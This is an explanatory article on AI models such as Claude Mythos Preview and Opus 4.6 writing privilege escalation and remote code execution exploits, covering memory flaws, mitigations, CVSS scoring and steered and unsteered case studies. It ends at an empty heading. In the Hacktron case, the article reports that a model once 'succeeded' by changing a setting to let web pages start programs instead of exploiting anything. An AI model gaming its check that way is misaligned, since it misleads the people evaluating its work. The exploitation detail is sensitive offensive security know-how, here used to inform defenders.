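# AI models that write privilege escalation and remote code execution exploits on their own

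## What are local privilege escalation and unauthenticated remote code execution?

Local privilege escalation and remote code execution are two ways of taking control of a computer through a flaw in its software. In a local privilege escalation (LPE), someone with a limited account on a machine gains a more powerful one, usually the account that controls everything else. In remote code execution (RCE), someone makes a machine run commands of their choice over a network. The attack is unauthenticated if it needs no account, password or other credential on the target. An exploit is the program or input that achieves either result, and writing exploits has long been work for specialists. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic say that a skilled researcher usually needs days to weeks to write an exploit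 for a single flaw, even one that is already public. They were describing a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had begun to write exploits by itself.

### Accounts, root and the kernel

An operating system uses accounts to let many people and programs share one machine while keeping their data separate. Each file belongs to an account, and each running program acts for one. A program acting for one user cannot ordinarily open another user's private files or stop that user's programs. Services, which are background programs that wait for requests (such as web servers, databases and mail servers), often have their own accounts with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over a service gains little else. On Unix-like systems such as Linux and FreeBSD, the root account is exempt from these limits. It can read and change every file, install software, create accounts and erase the logs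 that record these actions. Windows has equivalents under other names.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits. It directly controls memory, disks and network hardware, and the processor runs it in a privileged mode that ordinary programs cannot use. To open a file, a text editor must send a request to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the file's permissions allow access by the account running the editor, then either opens the file or returns an error.

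Ordinary programs cannot write to the kernel's memory. As Carlini and colleagues point out, this restriction keeps one user of a machine from accessing another's data. The kernel's memory records which account each running program acts for. Anyone who can alter that record can make an ordinary program run as root, which is why so many privilege escalations exploit kernel flaws. Others exploit a badly written program that already runs as root.

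### From a flaw to a working exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the design forbids, though it may not let them do much. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash any machine that answers ordinary internet connections. A crash is serious for a firewall or a router, but it doesn't give the attacker control. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets a malicious file write a few bytes outside the memory set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. A third flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the software cloud providers use to run many customers' systems on one physical computer. It let a hostile customer write into the host's memory, but Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit from it.

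Writing an exploit is much harder than crashing a program, because the attacker has to make the program go wrong in a chosen way. That means combining partial capabilities, such as reading memory that should be out of reach, and getting past the system's security protections. Anthropic grades its models' results on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program executes next. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos crashed the machine with 18 of 21 kernel flaws and produced eight distinct exploits. Headline counts of bugs found or systems crashed therefore measure much less than the ability to take over a system.

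A proof of concept falls between a crash and a dependable exploit. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities, uses the term for code that does not work in all situations and may need substantial changes by a skilled attacker. It defines functional exploit code as code that works in most situations where the vulnerability exists. Researchers often use "proof of concept" more loosely, for anything from a file that crashes a program to a finished attack, so it helps to ask what the code did when someone ran it, and on which system. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel exploits would probably break if someone rebuilt the kernel with different settings.

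Public exploit code does not mean that attackers are using it. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, maintained by the university's security staff, lists nine flaws from 2026, with release dates from May to July. All nine have public proof-of-concept code and a patch, but the staff mark only two as actively exploited.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is one that has already been disclosed, usually with a fix, but is still present on many machines. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways worse, because everyone knows the flaw exists and the published fix shows attackers where to look. According to Axios, most attacks use known flaws that companies have not patched, partly because IT teams have to test a fix before they install it and often have to take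 systems offline to do so.

A model that exploits an N-day may be recalling a published walkthrough, and Mythos Preview did refer to such walkthroughs in a few cases. A test on a previously undiscovered flaw rules this out, because the model cannot have memorised the flaw.

### Where the attacker starts and ends

Two questions are enough to tell the kinds of exploit apart: where does the attacker start, and what does the attacker end with?

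| Attack | Where the attacker starts | What the attacker ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Local privilege escalation | A limited account, or a program already running on the machine | Root |
| RCE in a service with a limited account | The network | Commands with that service's few permissions |
| The same RCE, followed by an LPE | The network | Root, in two steps |
| RCE in a network service inside the kernel | The network | Control of the whole machine, in one step |
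| Remote crash | The network | An outage |

The initial access that an LPE requires can be easy to get. The attacker might be a student on a shared university server, someone with a stolen password, or the author of a program that an employee installed by mistake.

The term "remote code execution" describes only where the attacker starts. The attacker's commands run with whatever permissions the flawed program had, and those may be few. FIRST gives the example of a network service that runs with administrator privileges by default but with reduced privileges at one organisation. An analyst there may lower the rated damage for the same flaw from high to low in every category. Web browsers similarly process untrusted pages inside a sandbox, a compartment with very few permissions, so an attacker who runs code there does not yet control the computer.

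An LPE can also serve as the second half of a remote attack. Working with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues chained a browser exploit, a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation to build a web page that lets its author write to the operating system's kernel when a victim visits it. Administrators who dismiss an LPE because outsiders have no accounts on their servers are overlooking such chains.

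Some network services run inside the kernel, such as FreeBSD's server for NFS (the Network File System, which lets one machine open files stored on another). An attacker who gets code to run in such a service already has kernel privileges, so they don't need a separate privilege escalation exploit.

### What "unauthenticated" leaves out

"Unauthenticated" means that the attacker needs no credentials on the target. The term often appears with "no user interaction", which means that no user has to click a link, open a file or visit a page. An attack through a malicious web page does need user interaction, because someone must visit the page. An attacker can use an exploit that meets both conditions at any time, and a program can try it against one address after another.

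Both phrases leave out the state of the target, which can considerably limit where an exploit works. The vulnerable service may be one that few people turn on, or a firewall may block the port, the numbered entrance through which outside traffic reaches the service. The flaw may also be in an optional module that most kernels never load. Local exploits have similar conditions. The two Linux privilege escalations that Carlini and colleagues describe in most detail need a permission to reconfigure the machine's networking, which is not a default and which most hardened machines disable.

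The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) shows that an advisory can be unclear about whether an attack requires authentication. It describes a flaw in the code that checks signed requests to the NFS server. An attack on the kernel requires an optional module to be loaded and the attacker to be able to send packets to the server. The project's staff wrote that the flaw "does not require the client to authenticate itself first", but, under the heading of impact, that code execution is possible "by an authenticated user". Those statements are hard to reconcile, and the flaw's official severity depends on which one an analyst follows.

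### How a severity score treats the difference

That severity is a number from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Vendors and public databases usually publish it next to a vulnerability's CVE number, its public identifier. The analyst fills in eight entries, and a formula turns them into a base score. In version 3.1, each choice has a numerical weight. For a flaw whose damage stays within the system that contains it, the rule is:

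Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

The base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. For example, two flaws might both give an attacker full control of a machine, but anybody on the network can exploit the first, while the second requires an ordinary account on the machine.

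| Entry | Remote flaw, no account needed | Local flaw, ordinary account needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | **Network (0.85)** | **Local (0.55)** |
| Attack Complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges Required | **None (0.85)** | **Low (0.62)** |
| User Interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | High (0.56 each) | High (0.56 each) |
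| Exploitability | 3.89 | 1.83 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Base score | 9.8 (Critical) | 7.8 (High) |

Only two entries differ, both describing the start of the attack, and the damage is identical. FIRST justifies giving network attacks more weight on the grounds that more people could carry them out, possibly anyone on the internet.

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists both profiles among the four most common in the US National Vulnerability Database. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw from 2026, is a recent example of the local profile. OSV's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) gives it exactly the entries in the right-hand column and a score of 7.8. It is one of the two flaws that UW–Madison's staff mark as actively exploited, so a score below "Critical" is a poor reason to delay a patch.

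The FreeBSD flaw doesn't fit exactly in either column. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-4747* gives it a score of 8.8, with an exploitability of 2.8. The formula produces those figures for a network attack that does the same damage but requires an ordinary account. The score would have been 9.8 if the analyst had treated the attacker as unauthenticated and entered "None" under Privileges Required.

The weights reflect only expert judgement. Experts sorted a set of real vulnerabilities by severity, and hired mathematicians fitted an equation to their judgements. Mell and colleagues tested the equation against the rankings of twelve specialists from the group that maintains the system. They found that its scores lay on average 0.13 points from the nearest scale fully consistent with the specialists' combined view. A gap of a tenth of a point between two scores therefore means little, but a gap of two points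 reflects a real difference in expert opinion.

The base score leaves out most of the conditions discussed above. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, FIRST tells analysts to score the flaw as though the target had that configuration. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that this does not extend to settings the product's documentation warns against. The attack vector is still "Network" even when attackers can reach the service only from inside a company. A 9.8 therefore describes how bad the flaw is on a machine that is exposed to it, but not how many such machines exist.

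The scale also leaves out the work that goes into an attack, which is the part that AI models change. Analysts are supposed to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target well. Whether anyone has written an exploit affects the score only through an optional adjustment, which vendors rarely publish. With everything else equal, the remote flaw in the table scores 9.0 after that adjustment when no exploit exists and 9.8 when a reliable, automated one is widely available. The scores differ by less than a point, although the two situations are very different for a defender.

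In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues claimed that Mythos Preview had autonomously obtained local privilege escalation exploits on Linux and other operating systems. They also claimed that the model had autonomously written a remote code execution exploit for FreeBSD's NFS server that "granted full root access to unauthenticated users".

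## What has to happen between a software flaw and a root shell?

A root shell is a command prompt that runs every command as root. An attacker exploiting a memory-handling error usually has to complete six stages to get a root shell: trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory, learn where things lie in memory, redirect the program's execution, change privileges, and leave the system running. Modern systems obstruct most of these stages with mitigations, protections that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. A flaw in a program's logic can let an attacker skip most of the stages, which makes the exploit unusually reliable.

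### How programs mishandle memory

A program keeps its data at numbered locations in memory, called addresses. Short-lived data goes on the stack. The stack also holds return addresses, the locations where the processor continues when the current piece of code finishes. Longer-lived data goes on the heap, where the program requests a block of memory when it needs one and releases it afterwards. In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, programmers have to make sure that a program stays inside its own blocks, because neither language checks this while the program runs.

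A buffer overflow happens when a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess overwrites the adjacent memory. On the stack, that memory can include a return address, and an attacker who overwrites it can choose where the processor goes next. The flaw in FreeBSD's file server is a buffer overflow because the server copied part of a network request into a space on the stack that was too small.

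A use-after-free is a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. By then, the system may have given that memory to another part of the program. If an attacker can fill the memory with data of their choice, the old code will use it as if it were the original data and may follow an address the attacker put there.

A race condition is a flaw that appears only when two operations happen in the wrong order. Kernels are prone to races because they do many things at once on several processors. A race often leads to one of the other errors. LWN's *Remote code execution on Linux systems with multipath TCP* describes a recent example in Linux. While one thread (a single line of work inside the kernel) is answering a repeated connection request, another completes the connection and releases a record that the first still needs. The first thread then uses the released memory,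 but only if the two events coincide almost exactly.

### From a crash to control

Many tests of AI models have counted a crash as a successful exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities and checks each one separately, using flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Two of the 16 only require the model's input to reach the faulty code, three more cover making that code misbehave, and the other eleven come after the crash.

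To trigger a flaw, the attacker needs an input that passes every earlier check and reaches the faulty code. The program then usually crashes, because it tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use and the operating system stops it.

The attacker then looks for a way to make the error repeatedly do something useful, such as read or write forbidden memory. Researchers call this ability a primitive. An attacker who can write any value to any address has nearly finished the exploit. One who can only write a few bytes past the end of a block needs something valuable to be stored there, so attackers often arrange memory in advance. In a heap spray, for example, they make the program create many copies of an object so that one of them probably ends up where the faulty write will land.

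A single flaw often provides only one primitive, such as a memory read or a memory write. Carlini and colleagues note that neither is much use alone when all the defences are on, so Mythos Preview had to chain flaws together. In one of its Linux exploits, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, the second let the model's program read an important kernel record, and the third let it write to memory the kernel had already released. A heap spray put the right object where that write would land, and the program became root. The team reports nearly a dozen such chains of two to four flaws.

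To redirect execution, the attacker overwrites an address that the processor will later follow, such as a return address. The processor then runs instructions the attacker selected. Some exploits skip this stage. An attacker who can write precisely to kernel memory may instead change the kernel's record of which account a program runs under, and the kernel then runs only its normal code.

An attacker who runs code inside the kernel still has to turn that into a root shell, either by marking one of their own programs as root or by making the kernel start a new program as root. The shell must have root power over the whole machine. Linux can also give a program a user namespace, a private set of accounts in which the program appears to be root but has no such power outside it. To rule out this limited kind of root, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on 898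 real vulnerabilities, sets up its kernel tasks so that the secret that proves success is on a disk that root inside a user namespace can't read.

Finally, the exploit has to keep the system running. It leaves damaged data behind, and if the kernel uses that data later, the machine may crash and the attacker loses the access just gained. The exploit has to repair the damage or make sure that nothing touches it. *MAD Bugs*, by the security company Calif, describes exploiting the FreeBSD flaw with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Each round of that attack kills one of the file server's threads. FreeBSD starts eight of them per processor, so the test machine needed at least two processors to last through the attack. Anthropic has pointed out that stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell, because in practice an attacker may get only one attempt.

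### What each mitigation blocks

Mitigations have accumulated over decades, mostly in response to particular attack techniques. Each one removes a shortcut, so attackers need something extra to replace it.

| Mitigation | What it blocks | What the attacker then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary: a secret value placed in front of the return address, which the program checks before it returns | Overflows that run across the stack into the return address | A way to read the secret, or a flaw that bypasses it |
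| Non-executable memory: the processor refuses to run data as code | Sending new code to the target and jumping to it | Useful code that is already there |
| KASLR (kernel address space layout randomisation): the kernel loads at an unpredictable position at each start | Attacks that rely on known kernel addresses | A leaked address, or a lucky guess |
| Sandbox: the program runs with very few permissions | Using one hijacked program to control the machine | A second flaw, in the sandbox or the kernel |
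| Control-flow integrity: the program checks that each jump or return goes to an approved place | Jumps to arbitrary instructions | An attack that uses only approved destinations, or one that changes only data |
| Memory tagging: the processor compares a label on each block with a label on the address used to reach it | Many overflows and uses of released memory | The right label, or an error that stays within one block |

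The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, decides which functions get a stack canary. FreeBSD's kernel used a setting that added canaries only to functions with buffers of text characters. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the overflowed buffer was declared as a list of integers, so its function had no canary.

Attackers usually get around non-executable memory with return-oriented programming. They find short runs of instructions already in the program or the kernel, each ending with a return, and write a list of their addresses onto the stack. The processor runs them in the order listed, which carries out the attack using the system's own code.

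Such a list consists entirely of addresses, and KASLR makes it useless unless the attacker knows where the kernel is. But KASLR normally moves the kernel's code as one piece, so one leaked address can reveal where all of it is. Ordinary programs have an equivalent protection, ASLR, which places several regions of memory independently. Lee and Brumley therefore check separately for leaks from the program itself, its standard library and its stack.

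Control-flow integrity makes return-oriented programming much harder, because most of the instructions an attacker would reuse are not approved destinations. It doesn't prevent an attack that only changes data, such as the record of which account a program runs under. Memory tagging acts earlier, when the program first touches the wrong memory. Arm's version has 16 possible tags, so a random guess fails 15 times in 16, and the failure can stop the program. Some recent processors, including Apple's M5, have tagging built in.

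Sandboxes exist at several levels, and Chrome's JavaScript engine has one inside the program itself. Wang and colleagues explain that the engine refers to objects outside the sandbox by their number in a table instead of by their address, so an attacker who corrupts an object inside the sandbox can't use it directly to reach any address they like. Lee and Brumley rank reading and writing memory inside this sandbox below reading and writing anywhere in the program's memory.

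A program that is root in its own user namespace can use kernel functions normally off limits to ordinary users, such as those for setting up networks, and any of these may contain a flaw. If an administrator disables user namespaces for ordinary accounts, the flaws remain but many attackers can no longer reach them.

Carlini and colleagues divide mitigations into hard barriers and those that merely make exploitation tedious. They expect the tedious kind to weaken considerably, because a language model can do boring steps quickly and run many copies in parallel. That seems plausible for obstacles such as arranging memory by trial and error. Their examples of hard barriers are KASLR and the rule that memory can't be both writable and executable. KASLR is an odd choice, since it works only while the kernel's location in memory stays secret. Mythos Preview defeated it several times by finding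 a leak, and in one case the kernel was deliberately giving ordinary programs one of its own addresses. KASLR is better described as a barrier that requires the attacker to find an additional flaw. That can take a human team a lot of work, but it takes less for a model that finds flaws in bulk.

### Why it is harder from outside the machine

A local attacker can run programs on the target. They can look up the kernel version, build an identical machine to practise on, and adjust the exploit until it works there. On the target, their programs can make thousands of requests to the kernel, fill its memory with chosen objects, and measure how long operations take. The programs can start operations on two processors at almost the same moment, which helps trigger race conditions. After each attempt, a program can check what changed and act on the result.

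A remote attacker can only send network traffic and wait for a reply. They may not know exactly which kernel the target runs. Other users' traffic disturbs the memory they are trying to arrange, and network delays make their timing less precise. No reply could mean that the attempt failed, a firewall dropped the traffic, or the machine crashed. A crash could end the attack, because an administrator may notice and investigate. Even if nobody does, the kernel restarts at a new memory address, and the attacker loses everything they had learned about its memory.

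In results from April 2026, Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found many flaws that allow writes outside the proper memory, some of which an attacker could trigger remotely. According to Carlini and colleagues, Linux's layered defences prevented it from turning any of the remote flaws into a working exploit, though it did achieve several local privilege escalations. But in October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented a remote Linux exploit, built with an unreleased model, that needs no action by a user.

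Two toy calculations show how much depends on what happens after a failed attempt. The numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

*Toy calculation 1: guessing the kernel's position.* Suppose the kernel can load at any of 512 positions, all equally likely. A blind guess then succeeds once in 512 tries on average, or about 0.2% of the time. If every wrong guess crashes the machine, the kernel picks a new position when it restarts, so the attacker can't rule out the positions they have already tried. The chance of at least one success in 512 guesses is

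1 − (511/512)^512 ≈ 63%

If a restart takes two minutes, 512 guesses take about 17 hours, and nearly all administrators would notice a server crashing every two minutes. If wrong guesses were harmless, the attacker could try each position once and need at most 512 guesses. An attacker with a leaked address needs only one guess.

*Toy calculation 2: winning a race.* Suppose an attacker wins a race once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of winning at least once in 20,000 attempts is

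1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

At ten attempts per second, that takes about 33 minutes. A very unreliable flaw can therefore be practical to exploit, provided that losing does no harm. But if one attempt in 1,000 crashes the machine, a crash is ten times as likely as a win on each attempt, so the chance of winning before the first crash is only 1 in 11.

In the remote Linux attack from October, losing the race was harmless. According to IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel*, a loss only makes a connection attempt fail, so the exploit could keep trying until it leaked a kernel address, which took 48 minutes. The race would have been far less useful if each loss had risked a crash.

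### Why logic flaws need so few stages

A program has a logic flaw when it doesn't do what its rules require. A login page that accepts an empty password has a logic flaw, even if it handles memory perfectly. An attacker may not need to corrupt memory, find addresses or redirect execution to exploit such a flaw, because the program is running as its code directs.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), the Linux privilege escalation, is a logic flaw involving the page cache, where Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory to avoid rereading them from disk. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a note from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, traces the flaw to a part of the kernel that encrypts data for ordinary programs. A mistake there lets any user write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they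 can read, even if they don't have permission to change the file.

Some of those files are setuid programs, which run with their owner's permissions no matter who starts them. The tool for changing one's own password is usually one of them, because it has to run as root to update a protected file. If an attacker alters the cached copy of a setuid program owned by root, Linux will run the altered version as root the next time someone starts it.

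The attacker can skip most of the usual work. Ordinary requests trigger the flaw and immediately give the attacker a precise write. The attacker chooses a position within a file, not an address in memory, so KASLR makes no difference. They don't need to redirect the kernel's execution either, because Linux starts the altered program and gives it root privileges as usual. The kernel's records stay intact, so there is little to repair afterwards.

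Copy Fail resembles a memory error in that the kernel writes to a place it shouldn't. But the kernel has a valid reference to the cached file and wrongly treats that file as space for its own results, so a canary or a check on jumps doesn't detect the write. CERT/CC says that a user can perform the write reliably, without races or any dependence on timing. A public script of 732 bytes gains root on many Linux distributions released since 2017, whereas an exploit that relied on kernel addresses would normally need adjustments for different versions.

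Defences help if they keep attackers away from the faulty code or limit what root can reach. CERT/CC recommends installing the fixed kernel or, until that is possible, turning off the affected module. Administrators can also block programs in containers from using the module. Containers are isolated compartments that share one kernel, so an attacker may be able to use Copy Fail to break out of one. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so someone who becomes root inside it can't use this flaw directly to reach the host.

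CERT/CC also warns that the change can get past tools that check files for tampering, because Linux never writes the altered copy back to disk. A tool that examines the disk directly would miss the change, but one that reads the file through the running kernel normally receives the cached copy, so it could notice the change while that copy is still in memory. A restart removes the evidence, because Linux then reads the original file from disk again.

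Logic flaws are easier to exploit than memory errors but often harder to find. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, work well for memory errors, but a logic flaw usually causes no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic flaws break implicit rules about how the software should behave, and that automated tools rarely detect these violations. To recognise one, a person or a tool has to work out what the code is meant to do. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview does this reliably, but that they can't confirm its reports of logic flaws as dependably as its reports of memory errors.

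CERT/CC credits the discovery of Copy Fail to Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, with assistance from Xint Code, the company's AI-based tool for analysing source code. The discoverers say that Lee started from the idea that the kernel's encryption code could end up handling pages of cached files, and that nobody had looked closely at the consequences. Xint Code then searched the kernel's whole cryptographic subsystem in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it reported. The case is good evidence that AI can speed up an expert's search, but it doesn't show that a model can find and exploit such a flaw alone.

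Lee reported the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, according to *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* by the security company Tenable. The developers committed a fix on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 29 April. When Tenable published its account, a working exploit was already public, but some major distributions had not yet shipped the fix.

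## How does a model build an exploit, and how much does a human contribute?

A model builds an exploit by trial and error. It reads the target's source code, guesses where a flaw lies or how to use one, writes an input to test the guess, runs the target on that input, and revises the guess. Humans always supply at least a target and a machine to work on. In some published cases, they also chose the flaw and steered the model for hours. People call all of these exploits AI-written, so it helps to check what the human did in each case.

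### The working loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a scaffold, to run programs. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a test machine and adds the output to the text the model reads next. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

ExploitBench, the test built by Lee and Brumley, uses a simple scaffold with six tools. One describes the task, three handle files, one runs any command on the test machine, and one grades an attempt. The machine holds the source code of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, as well as prebuilt copies of the engine and a debugger, which pauses a running program and displays its memory. The model can rebuild the engine with extra checks at a suspicious spot in the code, but the grader uses an unmodified copy. Each run lasts up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one tool use.

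When the program crashes, the debugger shows the model which instruction failed and which address the program was trying to use. If that address contains a number from the model's own input, the model has found something it can control. Its next experiment is to change that number and see what happens.

Many experiments fail, so a model also has to switch approaches when one isn't working. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual machine with debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them, and asked it to find flaws, not exploit them. One target was GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The model tried fuzzing and then read the code, but found nothing significant. It then searched the project's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. It found one instance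 that let it crash the program.

### Anthropic's scaffold

For Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues used a similarly simple set-up. They put the target program and its source code in a container with no internet access. They ran the model there in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model edit files and run commands, with a one-paragraph prompt that was essentially a request to find a vulnerability. Each run ended with either a report that the model had found nothing or a bug report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the bug.

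Each copy of the model concentrates on a different file, because hundreds of copies with the same prompt would keep finding the same bug. The model first rates the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. The copies start with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy checks whether each reported bug is real and interesting, which removes bugs that are real but trivial.

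The team added a request for exploits to the prompt so that staff could report the most severe bugs first. With that prompt, Mythos Preview spent several hours going through hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel and produced the exploit for the NFS server. The scaffold divides up the work and filters the results but contains almost no knowledge of how to attack software, so the skill in the exploit must have come from the model.

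### One exploit from start to finish

Anthropic's *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) looks much more closely at an exploit by the older Opus 4.6. It uses the model's transcripts to trace how the model attacked a Firefox flaw that Mozilla has since fixed.

The flaw was in the part of Firefox that runs WebAssembly, a form of compiled code that web pages can include. WebAssembly code comes in modules that call each other's functions. Each function declares what it accepts, such as a number or a reference to an object, and the browser has to check that the calling module's declaration matches. When a function was wrapped in a particular way, Firefox removed the wrapper and stored the inner function without making this check. One module could then send a number that the other would treat as the address of an object, an error called type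 confusion.

The team gave Opus 4.6 a virtual machine, the flaws it had already found in Firefox, inputs that triggered crashes, and a task verifier, a program that checks whether an attempt has reached its goal. The exploit had to read a secret file and write a copy elsewhere, which the JavaScript engine cannot normally do. The team ran the test about 350 times, varying the hints about which code to look at.

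The model started on a different flaw, a use-after-free, and wrote a plan to leak addresses, gain the ability to read and write any memory, and then take over execution. It kept the plan when it switched to CVE-2026-2796. The crashing input for that flaw made Firefox treat the number 4 as an address, and the model recognised that it could substitute any number. Small changes to the input gave it two primitives, one that revealed an object's address and one that made Firefox accept a chosen address as an object. Both worked on the first test. Ben Asher and colleagues attribute 95% of the work up to this point to the supplied input.

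The model then got stuck on the standard next step, which is to change a data buffer's record of where its contents are stored, so that using the buffer reads or writes memory of the attacker's choice. It concluded that changing the record required the ability to write memory, which it was still trying to gain. After exploring alternatives, it applied the same type confusion to a different kind of object, a structure with several fields. The processor reads or writes a field by accessing memory at a fixed distance from the structure's address, so a false address lets the attacker choose which memory is accessed. The model could now read and write memory this way, so it returned to its plan, built a false buffer and passed the verifier.

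The reasoning is impressive, but the test was much easier than attacking a real browser. The target was a stripped-down version of the JavaScript engine, without Firefox's sandbox. Exploiting the flaw required no careful arrangement of memory and no second flaw. Five other Claude models failed the same test, and Opus 4.6 succeeded with only two flaws in the experiment. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost at about $4,000, which is roughly $11 per run but $2,000 per working exploit.

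### Four levels of help

Opus 4.6 received flaws and crashing inputs, while Mythos Preview received only the FreeBSD source code and a request. At the other extreme, a person may guide the model throughout, as in *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), an experiment by the security company Hacktron. The table arranges such cases by what the human supplies.

| What the human supplies | What the model must do | Capability tested | Example |
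|---|---|---|---|
| Only a target | Find a flaw, judge whether it is exploitable, and exploit it | Discovery and exploitation together | Mythos Preview on FreeBSD's file server |
| A known flaw or its patch | Work out how to trigger the flaw, then exploit it | Turning public information into an attack | ExploitBench |
| An input that triggers the crash | Turn the crash into control | Exploit writing alone | Opus 4.6 on CVE-2026-2796 |
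| Repeated steering | Carry out the work while a person picks flaws and stops dead ends | What a person and a model can do together | Hacktron's Chrome experiment |

The table ranks cases by how much help the model had, but the tasks also differed in difficulty. Hacktron's model had the most help but attacked one of the best-defended programs in wide use, whereas the faulty function in FreeBSD's file server had no stack canary. The fairest comparison is between two models on the same FreeBSD flaw. Calif had to guide Opus 4.6 to an exploit, but Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview needed no such guidance.

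Some cases fall between two rows. For a test on Linux, Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel flaws, and the model chose the 40 that looked exploitable. Choosing a promising flaw takes skill, and that skill was the main thing Hacktron's model lacked.

### Hacktron's steered exploit

The chat application Discord contains its own copy of Chrome. In April 2026 that copy was nine major versions out of date, so it still had flaws that Google had already fixed. Discord's main window also runs without the browser sandbox, so an attacker needed only two flaws, one to corrupt memory inside V8 and one to escape V8's internal sandbox.

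Hacktron's researcher asked Opus 4.6 to read through V8's recent fixes and pick a flaw to exploit. Over 22 sessions, the model tried 27 approaches that failed. The researcher then assigned it CVE-2026-5873, a flaw the model had come across without recognising how workable it was. Nobody had published an exploit for it, but the model took about a day to turn it into a way to read and write V8's memory, using only the published fix. For the second flaw, the researcher chose a sandbox escape that was already public. The model's version followed a technique reported by Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench.

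After a week of work, the exploit opened the Calculator app, a traditional, harmless way to show that an exploit can start programs. The work took 2.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. The test ran on a separate copy of the old Chrome with its sandbox switched off. An attack on Discord would also have needed a way to get the malicious page into the app.

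The researcher contributed more than his description of his role as "purely operational" suggests. He describes it that way because he never used the debugger or explained how V8 works, but he chose both flaws, and he could recognise a dead end because he had been publishing exploits of this kind since 2022. When the model got stuck on something he didn't understand either, he had to learn it before he could help. He valued his time at $4,000, which would make human labour almost two-thirds of the total cost.

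Hacktron also lists what went wrong when the model worked unsupervised. The model assumed how memory was laid out when it could have checked. In long sessions it lost track of what it had tried and repeated its failures. Once it opened Calculator without exploiting anything, by changing a setting to let web pages start programs.

About three months later, the same researcher repeated the exercise with newer models and a much more recent version of Chrome. In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, Pedhapati reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed a V8 exploit in three days for $1,597, with "limited nudges". The model delegated large parts of the task to 74 copies of itself, run as sub-agents. Most of the earlier problems did not appear, and the model usually abandoned a bad idea once the evidence went against it.

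The run used 2.1 billion tokens, nearly as many as the Opus experiment, so the main reduction seems to have been in human effort. But Pedhapati doesn't report how many nudges or hours the run took, the two tasks were not identical, and his company's website announces a partnership with OpenAI. He also steered the experiment by deciding when to stop two weaker models that were making no progress.

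Lee and Brumley tested steering more systematically by running models with and without coaching partway through. They conclude that coaching can save time and money, but that a lack of it doesn't appear to be what limits a model's capability. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 capabilities out of 16 with guidance and 9.55 without, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic's Most Dangerous Model Was Accessed Without Authorization on Day One* (2026). This seems to contradict Hacktron's experience, where the exploit depended on the researcher. Apart from the difference between the models, the likely explanation is that ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and its patch in each run, so the model doesn't have to choose which flaw to pursue, as Opus 4.6 did when it wasted most of its tokens.

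### Who did the rest of the work?

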